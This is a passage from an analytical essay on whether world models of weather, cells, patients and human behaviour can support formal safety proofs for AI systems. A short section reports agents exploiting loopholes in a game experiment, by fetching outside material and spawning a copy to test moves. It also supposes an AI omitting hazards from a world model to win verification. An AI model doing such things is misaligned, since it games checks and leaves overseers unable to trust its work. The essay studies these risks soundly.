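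The extra training shows which patterns the network picks up most readily, so the failure doesn't prove that the network contained no trace of the law. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that fairly simple changes to training can produce better structure. They had the network predict positions as continuous numbers and added noise to its inputs, and it then represented orbits as ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it came to represent Newtonian forces.

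The failure is therefore not inherent to neural networks. But both studies could look for Newton's law inside the network because physicists already knew it, and nobody has an equivalent formula for a hospital ward. The limit on past positions also suits a system whose present positions and speeds determine its future.

### Forecasting storms stronger than any in the data

Weather is a good test of learned models because there are decades of records to train on, physics-based forecasts to compare against and new results every day. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) showed that Google DeepMind's GenCast beat the leading physics-based ensemble on 97.2 percent of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own learned model alongside its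 physics-based one in February 2025. The US weather agency NOAA followed in December with a learned model that needs about 0.3 percent of the computing power of its conventional counterpart. NOAA reported better forecasts of the paths of tropical cyclones but worse forecasts of their strength.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a learned model called FourCastNet could forecast storms stronger than any it was trained on. They removed all category 3 to 5 cyclones from its training data, retrained it and tested it on category 5 storms. It predicted the storms but made them far too weak, typically about category 2. Category 2 winds reach at most 110 miles per hour, while category 5 winds start at 157. The model did better when they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, so it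 could apply what it had learned from strong storms in other basins.

Learned weather models show a similar weakness on real record-breaking events. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found that a physics-based model forecast record heat, cold and wind better than three leading learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The learned models tended to underestimate the extremes, and underestimated them more when an event broke the old record by a wider margin.

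Standard scores average over many ordinary days, which is reasonable for a general forecast, but a proof about a sea wall or a power grid depends on the worst days. Physics-based models also make errors on those days because they approximate clouds and turbulence, and nobody has proven a bound on the error of either physics-based models or neural networks. Conservation of energy still holds in a record storm, which gives engineers some reason to trust the equations beyond the data. They have no comparable reason to trust a network in such conditions unless its designers built physical laws into it or tested it on similar extremes.

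### Learning a model that a verifier can read

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes a hybrid in which a neural network learns to group detailed observations into the simpler states of an abstract model. The agent measures the abstraction error, which is how far the abstract model's predictions differ from what happens in the environment. A model checker, a program that examines a model's possible runs, can then check the abstract model, with the abstraction error as a margin on the result.

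Suppose the checker finds that the abstract warehouse robot has at most a 0.1 percent chance of a collision in 1,000 steps. If the abstraction misjudges the probability of any set of next states by at most δ at every step, the real chance is at most

0.001 + 1,000·δ.

The bound is 0.2 percent if δ is one in a million, but it rises to 10.1 percent if δ is one in 10,000, which is probably too high to be useful. A network can therefore predict well by ordinary standards and still be too inaccurate for a long run.

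The bound also requires δ to hold wherever the robot goes. According to the proposal, current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume that the data come from a fixed distribution or that the agent has explored everything. Both assumptions fail when the robot learns a new route. The proposal is therefore to update the estimates as data arrive and to borrow from safe policy improvement, which considers every model that is consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it does better in all of them. So far, that method works mainly on small problems and needs a lot of data.

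Developers could also reward the language model that rewrites the world model during use if its program passes verification, but this part of the proposal is riskier. A warehouse program without forklifts is easier to prove safe than one with them, so training could favour world models that leave dangers out unless the reward also depends on how well the program matches fresh observations.

### What happened to ARIA's programme

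The main public attempt to build such tools is ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Its original plan, published in 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The organizers hoped this would build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through a gatekeeper that checks the AI's proposals. They set aside £18 million for a non-profit to develop the machine learning.

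They cancelled that part in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says that the last four or five leading AI models were all more capable than expected. Dalrymple thought that many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would probably arrive without it, and that more likely than not no team would be selected. The £18 million went to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs.

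Ammann's programme then dropped its planned second phase of applications to physical systems, but let first-phase projects finish. The second phase was meant to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to AI than an open chat service. The programme says fast progress had disproved the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

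Ammann's programme turned first to cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects, because AI is making attacks easier and formally verified software has already withstood expert attackers. Dalrymple also said that feedback comes faster in information technology than elsewhere. In its latest call for proposals, the programme asks teams to work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks what they build.

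None of the stated reasons is that modelling the physical world proved too hard. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices before or after the programme ends in 2027. But software is the easiest place to begin, because much of a program's environment consists of other software and hardware that people designed and documented, so researchers will learn little from success there about how to model a crowd or a patient.

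### Who checks the model?

Proofs about software are becoming much easier to produce. Anthropic (2026), in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, reported in October that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs. The proofs for the seL4 kernel had taken people about 20 years of combined work. One of the new proofs shows that test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error, provided they run in a single thread on a RISC-V processor and their inputs stay within a fixed size. A proof checker can confirm this result, but someone still has to notice that it doesn't cover a company's server that runs many threads at once.

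Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as proofs grow, because people still have to understand these. For ordinary software, this can greatly reduce how much people read, since nobody needs to follow the proof or even the code if the specification is right. But people would have to read all of a world model, because the whole model is an assumption. If an AI system writes a 16,000-line model and a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, one reading takes 80 hours, and the system may have produced a new version by then.

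A shorter model is easier to review. The robot model by Mitsch and colleagues rests on a few limits, such as top speed and braking power. An engineer can ask whether anything could exceed each limit. Engineers can also have AI write the same model several times and compare the results. When Schwoebel and colleagues compared 30 programs, disagreement with the majority revealed every error without a false alarm. They warn that this won't work if every program misreads the same ambiguous sentence. Ammann's programme is funding tools that would show reviewers hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

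These tools will depend on AI, and the AI may not be trying to help. In early versions of his ARC-AGI-3 experiment, Rodionov found that one agent appeared to have downloaded outside material about its game, and another appeared to have started a second copy to try out moves. He blocked both loopholes and discarded the results. An AI could similarly get its plan approved by leaving a danger out of the world model. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can contribute depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.

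Omissions are particularly hard to find by reading the program. If an AI-written warehouse model leaves out falling shelves, no line of the program is wrong. Reviewers would do better to list the hazards themselves before they open the program and then check that it includes each one, though this would still miss any hazard that neither they nor the AI thought of.

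## Can living systems be predicted well enough for safety proofs?

Reviewers can list many of a warehouse's hazards because people designed most of what is in it. Nobody designed the human body, so anyone who models it starts with an incomplete list of parts. The same is true of far simpler organisms. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute built the bacterium JCVI-syn3.0 by removing nearly every gene it could live without. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that when they published the result, they didn't know exactly what 149 of the remaining genes did, about 31 percent of the total. For 79 of those, they couldn't even name a broad category.

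Even with a complete list of parts, living systems would be hard to predict. People differ, so the same pill can put several times as much drug in one person's blood as in another's. Processes at different scales also affect each other. A meal raises blood sugar within minutes and insulin lowers it, but months of high blood sugar can make the body respond less to insulin, which changes the constants needed to model the response to the next meal.

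Living things also evolve. If a tumour has a billion cells and 1 in 10 million has a mutation that protects it from a drug, about 100 cells survive treatment and can regrow the tumour, even though a model of the average cell would predict a cure.

### Simulating a whole bacterium

The most complete simulations of life so far are of JCVI-syn3A, a close relative of that bacterium with 493 genes. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated its entire life cycle in three dimensions, including how it copies its DNA, makes proteins, takes in nutrients, grows and divides. Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, reports that one 105-minute cycle took six days to compute, about 80 times as long as the cell takes.

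The simulated cells' average cycle time was within two minutes of the real one. The model also matched measurements of how long the cell's RNA messages last and how many ribosomes, the machines that build proteins, it contains. However, the team used experiments both to refine the simulation and to test it, and imaging data constrained how the simulated cell grew. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than a correct prediction of something nobody had measured, such as the effect of a new drug.

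The simulation averages over the motion of individual molecules instead of following every atom. It also includes poorly understood genes. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* listed 91 of the bacterium's 452 protein-coding genes as having unclear functions in 2019. Researchers have since assigned functions to all 452, according to the review *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, but they relied partly on comparing sequences and predicting protein structures.

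### Predicting what a gene does in a human cell

Human cells have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and nobody knows enough to write down all the reactions in a cell. Developers of "virtual cell" models train neural networks on experimental data instead. In a typical experiment, biologists turn one gene up or down and measure how active all the others become. The network then has to predict the results of experiments left out of its training data.

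Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep learning models with much simpler methods. In one test, the data came from leukaemia cells in which biologists had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The simple method predicted the effect of a pair by adding the separate effects:

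y(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(neither).

Here y is the activity of another gene on a logarithmic scale. If y is normally 5, but rises to 7 when A is activated and to 6 when B is activated, the prediction for activating both is 7 + 6 − 5 = 8. All seven models made larger errors than this sum did.

Adding up the separate effects of two changes can't predict interactions, where the combined effect differs from that sum. Interactions matter for safety because two changes that are harmless separately could be dangerous together. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found interactions in about 4 percent of the cases they examined, but none of the deep models detected them better than a method that always predicts no change. The models rarely predicted that two changes would reinforce each other, and correct predictions of this kind were rarer still.

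For genes not perturbed in the training data, no deep model consistently beat the average result of the training experiments. A linear model did best when it had data on the same kinds of perturbation in another cell line. The study used only four datasets, all from cancer cells. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 13 methods and 25 datasets, and found no method that consistently generalized to new cell types.

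Li and colleagues also show that a good score can be misleading. On most datasets, predicted and measured gene activity had a correlation above 0.95, and the scores were highest where the perturbation had little effect. A model can do well on this measure by predicting that almost nothing happens, so it is more revealing to test whether it predicts the changes. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that the large models do better on some newer measures, and describes the matter as unsettled.

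### What changed in 2026

The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, runs an annual contest for such models. In 2025 the models had to predict the effects of new perturbations in a type of cell they had trained on. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models didn't yet consistently beat naive baselines on all measures. Teams also found that simply making their predicted changes larger raised their score on one of the measures.

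The 2026 task was harder. Teams received data only on the undisturbed state of each test cell line and had to predict the effects of turning down particular genes (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). They could train on any other data. Illumina (2026), a maker of DNA sequencing machines, won with the help of its own atlas of perturbed cells. The second-place team, two independent researchers, used public data from 128 studies.

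According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the results of the Arc virtual cell competition, the leading teams started from real experiments on the same genes in other cells and adjusted the results to fit the new cell. Public data from a single cell line covered 277 of the 300 genes in the test. The third-placed team had a large network trained on over 37 million cells, but it too combined the network's output with earlier experiments.

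The models learned what cells have in common better than what makes them different. When the same gene was turned down in different cell lines, the real responses had a similarity of 0.55, but the ten models that did best on the validation data predicted similarities between 0.77 and 0.89. They also predicted too many effects. A typical perturbation significantly changed between 22 and 44 genes, while the winning model predicted about 500 changes. All the models did noticeably worse on a brain cancer cell line that reacted more strongly than the others.

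Google DeepMind's CellGemma, published on 1 December 2026, is a clearer advance. It predicts how a cell departs from the average response, so it can't score well by repeating the average. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues tested it in 32 settings held out from training (*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, 2026). It captured 49 percent of the recoverable signal, compared with 33 percent for the average response and 31 percent for the best earlier model of similar breadth. It also identified compounds that made cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to kill in laboratory tests, although the effect varied between cell lines.

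A large network has beaten the simple average, which the 2025 models couldn't do reliably. CellGemma is already useful for choosing experiments, because a wrong suggestion wastes only a laboratory test. But a safety proof would have to set a limit on what a compound could do in any patient's cells, including effects in the half of the signal that the model misses.

### Virtual patients with diabetes

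Type 1 diabetes shows how useful a narrower model can be. People with the disease make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. An artificial pancreas measures their blood sugar every few minutes, and its controller sets how much insulin a pump delivers. Too much insulin can kill, so developers once had to test each controller on animals before trying it on people. In January 2008, the FDA accepted a computer simulator from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova as a substitute for those animal trials.

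The simulator tracks sugar and insulin as they move between a few parts of the body. Its equation for the sugar in the blood, Gₚ, is

dGₚ/dt = EGP + Ra − U − E − k₁Gₚ + k₂Gₜ.

EGP is the sugar the liver releases, and Ra is the sugar arriving from a meal. U is the sugar the brain and other organs use without needing insulin, and E is the sugar lost in urine. The last two terms describe sugar moving into the tissues and back, and Gₜ is the amount in the tissues. Other equations describe how insulin spreads from under the skin, slows the liver's release of sugar and makes the tissues use more.

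The constants in these equations differ from patient to patient. The developers estimated them from experiments on more than 200 people without diabetes, in which chemical tracers showed where the sugar from a meal went. They then adjusted the constants for type 1 diabetes and generated 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. They sampled each patient's constants as a set, so that values that tend to occur together in real people also do so in the simulator.

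This variation is essential for testing a controller. Suppose a unit of insulin lowers one patient's blood sugar by 30 milligrams per decilitre and another's by 100. If both start at 200, a dose of 1.5 units brings the first to 155 but the second to 50, which is dangerously low. A controller tested only on a simulated average patient could pass and still endanger the second patient.

The simulator suits its purpose partly because the main danger acts through one quantity, blood sugar, which sensors can measure and which responds to insulin within hours. Researchers had also studied the relevant physiology for decades, and the simulator only had to replace animal trials, which are themselves an imperfect model of human patients. A controller that passes still goes through trials in which doctors watch volunteers closely and can give them sugar if the controller makes a mistake.

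It would be much weaker as the premise of a proof. Even if the virtual patients were a perfect random sample of real ones, 300 tests without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of about 1 percent. The original version also kept each patient's sensitivity to insulin constant through the day, so it couldn't show that a dose suitable at noon might be too large at night. The developers added daily variation in a later version. Having an infection or going for a long run can also change sensitivity, so a proof would have to include these effects or limit when the controller may operate.

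### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, six healthy volunteers at Northwick Park Hospital in London received TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. Within hours their immune systems were attacking their own organs, and all six needed intensive care. They survived, but one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

The dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram, 500 times as much, without apparent harm. Following the usual method, the developers converted the monkeys' dose to an equivalent human dose of about 16 milligrams per kilogram, then divided by 10 for safety to get 1.6. They then chose a dose 16 times lower than that.

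The margin depended on the antibody doing much the same thing in monkeys as in people. The developers had reason to expect this, because the antibody attaches to a receptor called CD28, and the part it attaches to is identical in both species. But in 2010, scientists at Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control reported that one class of immune cells carries CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys used for the tests. So the antibody activated these cells in people but couldn't have done so in the monkeys at any dose. Laboratory tests on human cells had also failed to show the reaction, because the antibody triggered it only when fixed to a surface, not when dissolved in liquid.

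A different calculation would have made the dose look alarming. If the concentration of a drug is C, and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of its receptors, the share it occupies is roughly

C/(C + K).

The volunteers' dose gave a concentration of about 19 nanomoles per litre, and K was about 1.9, so the antibody would have occupied about 91 percent of the receptors. To occupy 10 percent, the dose would have had to be about 90 times lower. This calculation uses human receptors, so it doesn't assume that monkeys are a good guide, but it doesn't predict how severely the body will react.

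In 2007, European regulators advised developers of high-risk drugs to consider the smallest dose expected to have any effect in people, and to leave time between dosing the first volunteers. The Northwick Park volunteers had been dosed about ten minutes apart. Another company later tested the same antibody, starting at a thousandth of the 2006 dose and increasing it gradually. Its volunteers did not suffer the same reaction.

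Like the Crater equation before the Columbia disaster, the animal tests seemed conservative because of a large margin along one dimension. The margin covered differences in dose, but the important difference was in which cells had the receptor.

### Could anyone prove a biological design harmless?

AI systems can already help design biological molecules, so some advocates of guaranteed safe AI hope to check these designs before anyone makes them. Andrew Dickson argues that precisely predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus and an entire human body over a period of years. The body has about 36 trillion cells, and he notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one bacterium with a minimal genome.

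The 2026 simulation extended that to a full cell cycle, but it doesn't make Dickson's whole-body simulation any more realistic. A human cell is thousands of times larger than the bacterium, and a human body contains trillions of cells.

Nora Ammann answers that ruling out harm doesn't require a precise prediction. A virus must enter human cells to infect anyone. If a cautious model shows that a design can't do this, nobody needs to simulate the rest of the body. She accepts that such a test would also forbid some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work, and that the full plan is beyond current capabilities.

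Her logic is sound, because blocking a step that an outcome requires prevents the outcome, just as a robot that can't reach an aisle can't hit anyone there. The same approach would have ruled out TGN1412, because the antibody was designed to activate human immune cells. But it would also rule out most other antibody drugs that act on those cells, including many that are safe.

The test rules out only harms that depend on the step it checks. Dickson notes that a genetic sequence can cause harm in several ways, not all of which involve infection. A proof that a design can't infect people therefore doesn't prove that it is harmless. Since viruses evolve, the proof would also have to cover any descendants of the design, or show that it can't reproduce.

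Even for one step, the model would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose a check tests 10 proteins in a design for interactions with 3,000 kinds of protein on human cells, or 30,000 pairs. If it raises a false alarm for 1 pair in 1,000, a harmless design will set off about 30 alarms. To clear 99 percent of harmless designs, assuming independent errors, the check could raise a false alarm for only about 1 pair in 3 million. Making it less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but it could then miss real dangers, which the proof does not allow. Nobody has a model of these interactions with a proven limit on its errors.

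Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote two of the papers that Dickson criticizes, says that under his proposal with Max Tegmark, a biosafety board would list approved sequences and a gatekeeper would stop a synthesis machine from making anything else. He says the proposal never involved deciding automatically which sequences are safe. One example in their paper is a synthesis machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. But Dickson is also responding to a more ambitious passage in the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, who hope to bound the risk of harmful uses for a given sequence.

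Checking whether a sequence is on an approved list only requires comparing text, so a proof that the gatekeeper releases only listed sequences needs no model of the body. It still needs assumptions about the machine, such as that nobody has tampered with it. Of the three positions, engineers could come closest to putting this one into practice now, but the board would have to answer the hard biological question of which sequences are safe to list.

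Dickson is right that nobody can currently prove an arbitrary new design harmless, but wrong that precise simulation is the only possible route. Ammann's route could work for particular harms if biologists establish that a step is necessary for the harm and can bound the errors in modelling it. The board can rely on the record of sequences that people have used safely for decades, but it would have to run experiments on a new design or refuse it.

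## Can human behaviour and societies be modelled for safety proofs?

The warehouse robot's proof needs only one fact about people, a limit on how fast they walk. A proof about a system that approves loans, directs a city's traffic or talks to patients would need many more. Some models of people predict what a particular person will do, some predict a total or an average over many people, and others, like the robot's, only set limits on what people might do. A model can succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

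### Predicting one person

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tested individual prediction on an unusually large scale. Their Fragile Families Challenge used a study that had followed children born in large US cities around 2000. The competing teams received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering each child's life from birth to age nine. They also received six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and eviction, for half of the families, and had to predict them for the rest. The score was

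R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)²/Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true outcome, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average in the training data. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1.

The best scores among the 160 teams were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.19 means that the typical error was only 10 percent smaller than it would be from guessing the average for every child, because √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9. The best entries were only somewhat better than a simple regression that Salganik and colleagues ran on four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education, and an earlier measure of the outcome. For eviction, which happened to about 6 percent of families, the models' errors were small for families who kept their homes and large for those who were evicted.

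Four years later, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They split the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

X is what the researchers know about a child, Y is the outcome and f is the prediction. The last term is learning error, which a better algorithm or data on more families could reduce. The other term is the variation in outcomes among children whose data are identical, which no algorithm can reduce. One girl's father died after the last survey available to the teams. A boy whose predicted grade average was 3.15 got 1.75 because he spent that school term taking online classes in the basement, where he often played video games. Lundberg and colleagues didn't find a short list of extra questions that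 would have helped much.

These results concern six outcomes predicted six years ahead, and many predictions are easier. A pedestrian's position in half a second depends mostly on their position now. But a system that decides on loans or medical care needs predictions months or years ahead.

### Simulated people

Language models offer another way to predict individuals' behaviour. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. For participants left out of the training, Centaur's average score corresponds to assigning a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person made, compared with 57 percent for specialised psychological models. Centaur beat those models in all but one experiment, and also in some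 experiments that weren't in its training data.

*Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) objects that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. If so, engineers have less reason to trust it in situations no experiment has covered, as with learned weather models in record storms. Even in familiar experiments, 64 percent is far from a guarantee.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built simulations of 1,052 individual Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours, and the participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money. A language model then had to reproduce answers it hadn't been given. The results below are from the latest version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5.

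| Method | Survey answers matched | Average error in money games (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 0.39 |
| Most common answer, or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The interviews made the simulations much better at reproducing opinions, but no better at predicting what people did with money. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that earn the most. For safety, the results on behaviour are more worrying than those on opinions, because most specifications concern what people do.

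Researchers call such a simulation of a real person a digital twin. An early test, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), reported 72 percent accuracy, which was 88 percent of people's own consistency when they answered the same questions again. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) then compared people from that dataset with their twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. It scored accuracy by how close each twin's answer came to the person's, relative to the range of possible answers. Twins given more than 500 of a person's earlier answers scored 0.748, twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins given earlier answers were better at ranking people, but the average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was still only about 0.20. Using Centaur as the underlying model made the twins worse, possibly because of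 how the questions were formatted.

Park and colleagues got better results partly because their interviews often covered the same material as the test. Participants stated the answer to about one survey question in ten during the interview, and what they said gave a basis for inferring about four in ten more. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) again found that many models' answers to personality questionnaires stay close to a typical person's, so a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured an individual.

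Simulated people also vary too little. The twins' answers had a smaller spread than the real ones in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Park and colleagues prompted Claude to simulate survey answers, and even the best-informed simulations had only 87 percent of the real spread. This matters because a safety proof has to cover people at the extremes. If a trait follows a bell curve, a model with 87 percent of the true spread makes people more than three standard deviations above average look about five times rarer than they are.

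### Predicting a crowd

Unpredictable differences in individual behaviour partly cancel out in a large group. Suppose each of a million homes has one kettle, with a 1 percent chance of being on at a given moment. If households act independently, the number of kettles in use will almost always be between 9,700 and 10,300. Nora Ammann says guaranteed safe AI suits problems where this effect, the law of large numbers, smooths out individual actions.

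Households don't act independently at half-time in a televised football match. A hundred thousand kettles might then be on at once, which is practically impossible under a model that assumes independence. A limit of a million kettles would hold whatever people's habits were, but a grid built for that would have a hundred times the capacity it usually needs. An engineer could choose a limit in between, but would have to justify it with evidence about shared causes such as football matches.

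Language models are moderately good at predicting how a population's survey answers are distributed. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measured error as the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted distribution to match the real one. On unseen questions from familiar families of surveys, its system had an error of 4.5 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6 percent for using the national figure. This improvement is useful for market research, but a safety proof needs a bound on the error, and these figures are averages.

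### People react to the model

A model of society can also fail because someone uses it. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about economic policy in 1976, and it is now called the Lucas critique. In older data, which reflected how people behaved under earlier policies, high inflation often went together with low unemployment. This suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and unemployment needn't fall.

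Machine learning researchers study a similar problem under the name performative prediction. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when people live with model θ, and let ℓ be the loss that measures the model's errors. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model θ* stable if

θ* minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)] over all θ, with z drawn from D(θ*).

In other words, once people have reacted to the model, retraining it on the new data gives the same model again.

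Suppose an app publishes the expected delay on a bridge. Without a forecast the delay is 30 minutes, but each minute of predicted delay sends enough drivers elsewhere to shorten the real delay by half a minute. If the forecast is p, the delay is

30 − 0.5p.

The app's developers train it on old data, so it predicts a delay of 30 minutes, but the actual delay is 15. They retrain it to predict 15, and the delay is 22.5. Further rounds of retraining produce delays of 18.75 and then 20.6 minutes, and the forecasts settle at 20, the stable point, where the forecast and the delay agree.

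If drivers react three times as strongly, the delay is 30 − 1.5p and the stable forecast is 12. But retraining from a forecast of 10 gives 15, then 7.5, then 18.75, and the swings keep growing. *Performative Prediction* proves that retraining converges when the loss has a suitable shape and people's reactions are weak enough, and that it can fail otherwise. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews gentler ways to retrain. For example, if the developers move the forecast only halfway towards each new measurement, it goes from 10 to 12.5 to 11.9 and settles at 12.

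*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that a stable model may have a much higher loss than a different model that leads people to behave differently. Stability also doesn't make the outcome safe. For example, an app could correctly predict ten accidents a month, and retraining could leave both the forecast and the number of accidents unchanged.

A proof can set limits on how drivers react to a forecast instead of predicting their exact reaction. Suppose the delay at a bridge would be 30 minutes without a forecast, and each minute of predicted delay shortens the real delay by between 0 and 1 minute. A forecast of 20 minutes then leads to a delay of 10 to 30 minutes, so a proof about ambulances could assume a delay of at most 30 minutes. The proof would fail if drivers saw the forecast, assumed that everyone else would stay away, and all drove to the bridge.

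### Limits instead of predictions

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that a simulator might estimate the accident rate of one self-driving system correctly and still be wrong about the next version, which might occasionally make an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers. For this reason, their rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), treat other drivers as nondeterministic within stated limits.

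For a car following another in the same lane, the safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f).

The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The front car may brake at any moment, at up to b_f. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b_r or more. The first three terms add up to the farthest the rear car can travel before it stops, and the last term is the shortest distance in which the front car can stop.

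Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second. The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 2 metres per second squared in that time, and then brakes at 4. The front car brakes at up to 8. The distance is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres.

If the rear car starts braking whenever the gap falls below the safe distance, it never hits the front car. The proof is by induction, like the one for the warehouse robot, and assumes that the front car stays within its limit.

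| What the front car does | Gap needed | Worst impact speed with a gap of 40.4 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | No impact |
| Brakes at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 6.3 m/s |
| Hits an obstacle and stops dead | 65.4 m | 14.1 m/s |

A car that always kept a gap of 65.4 metres would be safe in all three cases. But if every car were 5 metres long and kept that gap, a lane would carry about 1,000 cars an hour instead of 1,600. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and want regulators to set the limits.

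Drivers can break a regulator's limit, unlike a physical limit on walking speed. RSS allows for this. A car surrounded by others can't stop them from hitting it, so the rules guarantee only that a car which follows them won't cause an accident. If every car follows them, there are no crashes. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes such rules in assume-guarantee terms. The rules are a sensible way to share responsibility on a road, but they don't prevent injuries caused by drivers who break them.

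### When the danger is persuasion

Limits on speed and braking work because a collision requires physical movement. An AI system that talks to people can cause harm by getting them to do things almost anyone can do, such as send money, reveal a password or stop taking a medicine. A model that permits all of these after any message is sound but useless for proving safety, so a useful model has to rule out some reactions to some messages for every listener, including the unusual people whom simulations tend to miss.

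Ammann doesn't expect guaranteed safe AI to work for chatbots, because she thinks natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. But she also says the approach is meant for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly because they could exploit human psychology. The critic who asked for a sound over-approximation of human psychology also asked how anyone would write a specification that forbids exploiting it. One possible answer is to use such systems only for tasks with formally checkable solutions, but the critic asked how much of the economy's valuable work that would cover. Nobody has answered either question convincingly.

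Ammann's essay suggests a way to avoid modelling the listener. If a verifier proves that a solution is correct and that it is the only correct one, the AI system can only give that solution or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. With 15 acceptable solutions, there are 16 possible replies including declining, so the choice conveys at most 4 bits. A system that writes a 100-word message and has ten plausible choices for each word controls about 330 bits, which leaves plenty of room for manipulation. The restriction could work for a scheduling problem with a single best answer, but not for advice or conversation, where many replies are acceptable.

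Developers could instead test persuasion statistically. If 10,000 people talk to a system and none comes to harm, the rate of harm is below about 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence. Among 100 million similar users, that still allows up to about 30,000 cases. The limit also applies only while the system keeps talking in the same way, so the trial wouldn't cover new messages from a system later trained to be more persuasive.

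A more promising option is to assume that the AI system can persuade anyone it talks to, and limit what a persuaded person can do. Suppose a valve at a chemical plant opens only when two people turn separate keys, and the system talks to only one of them. The model can let that operator do anything, so a proof that the valve stays shut doesn't depend on the operator's psychology. The proof does have to assume that the operator can't steal the second key or talk its holder into using it. Daily limits on bank transfers similarly cap what a deceived customer can lose. Such measures don't help when the listener can cause the harm alone, for example by stopping a medicine.

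## What does it show when several imperfect models agree?

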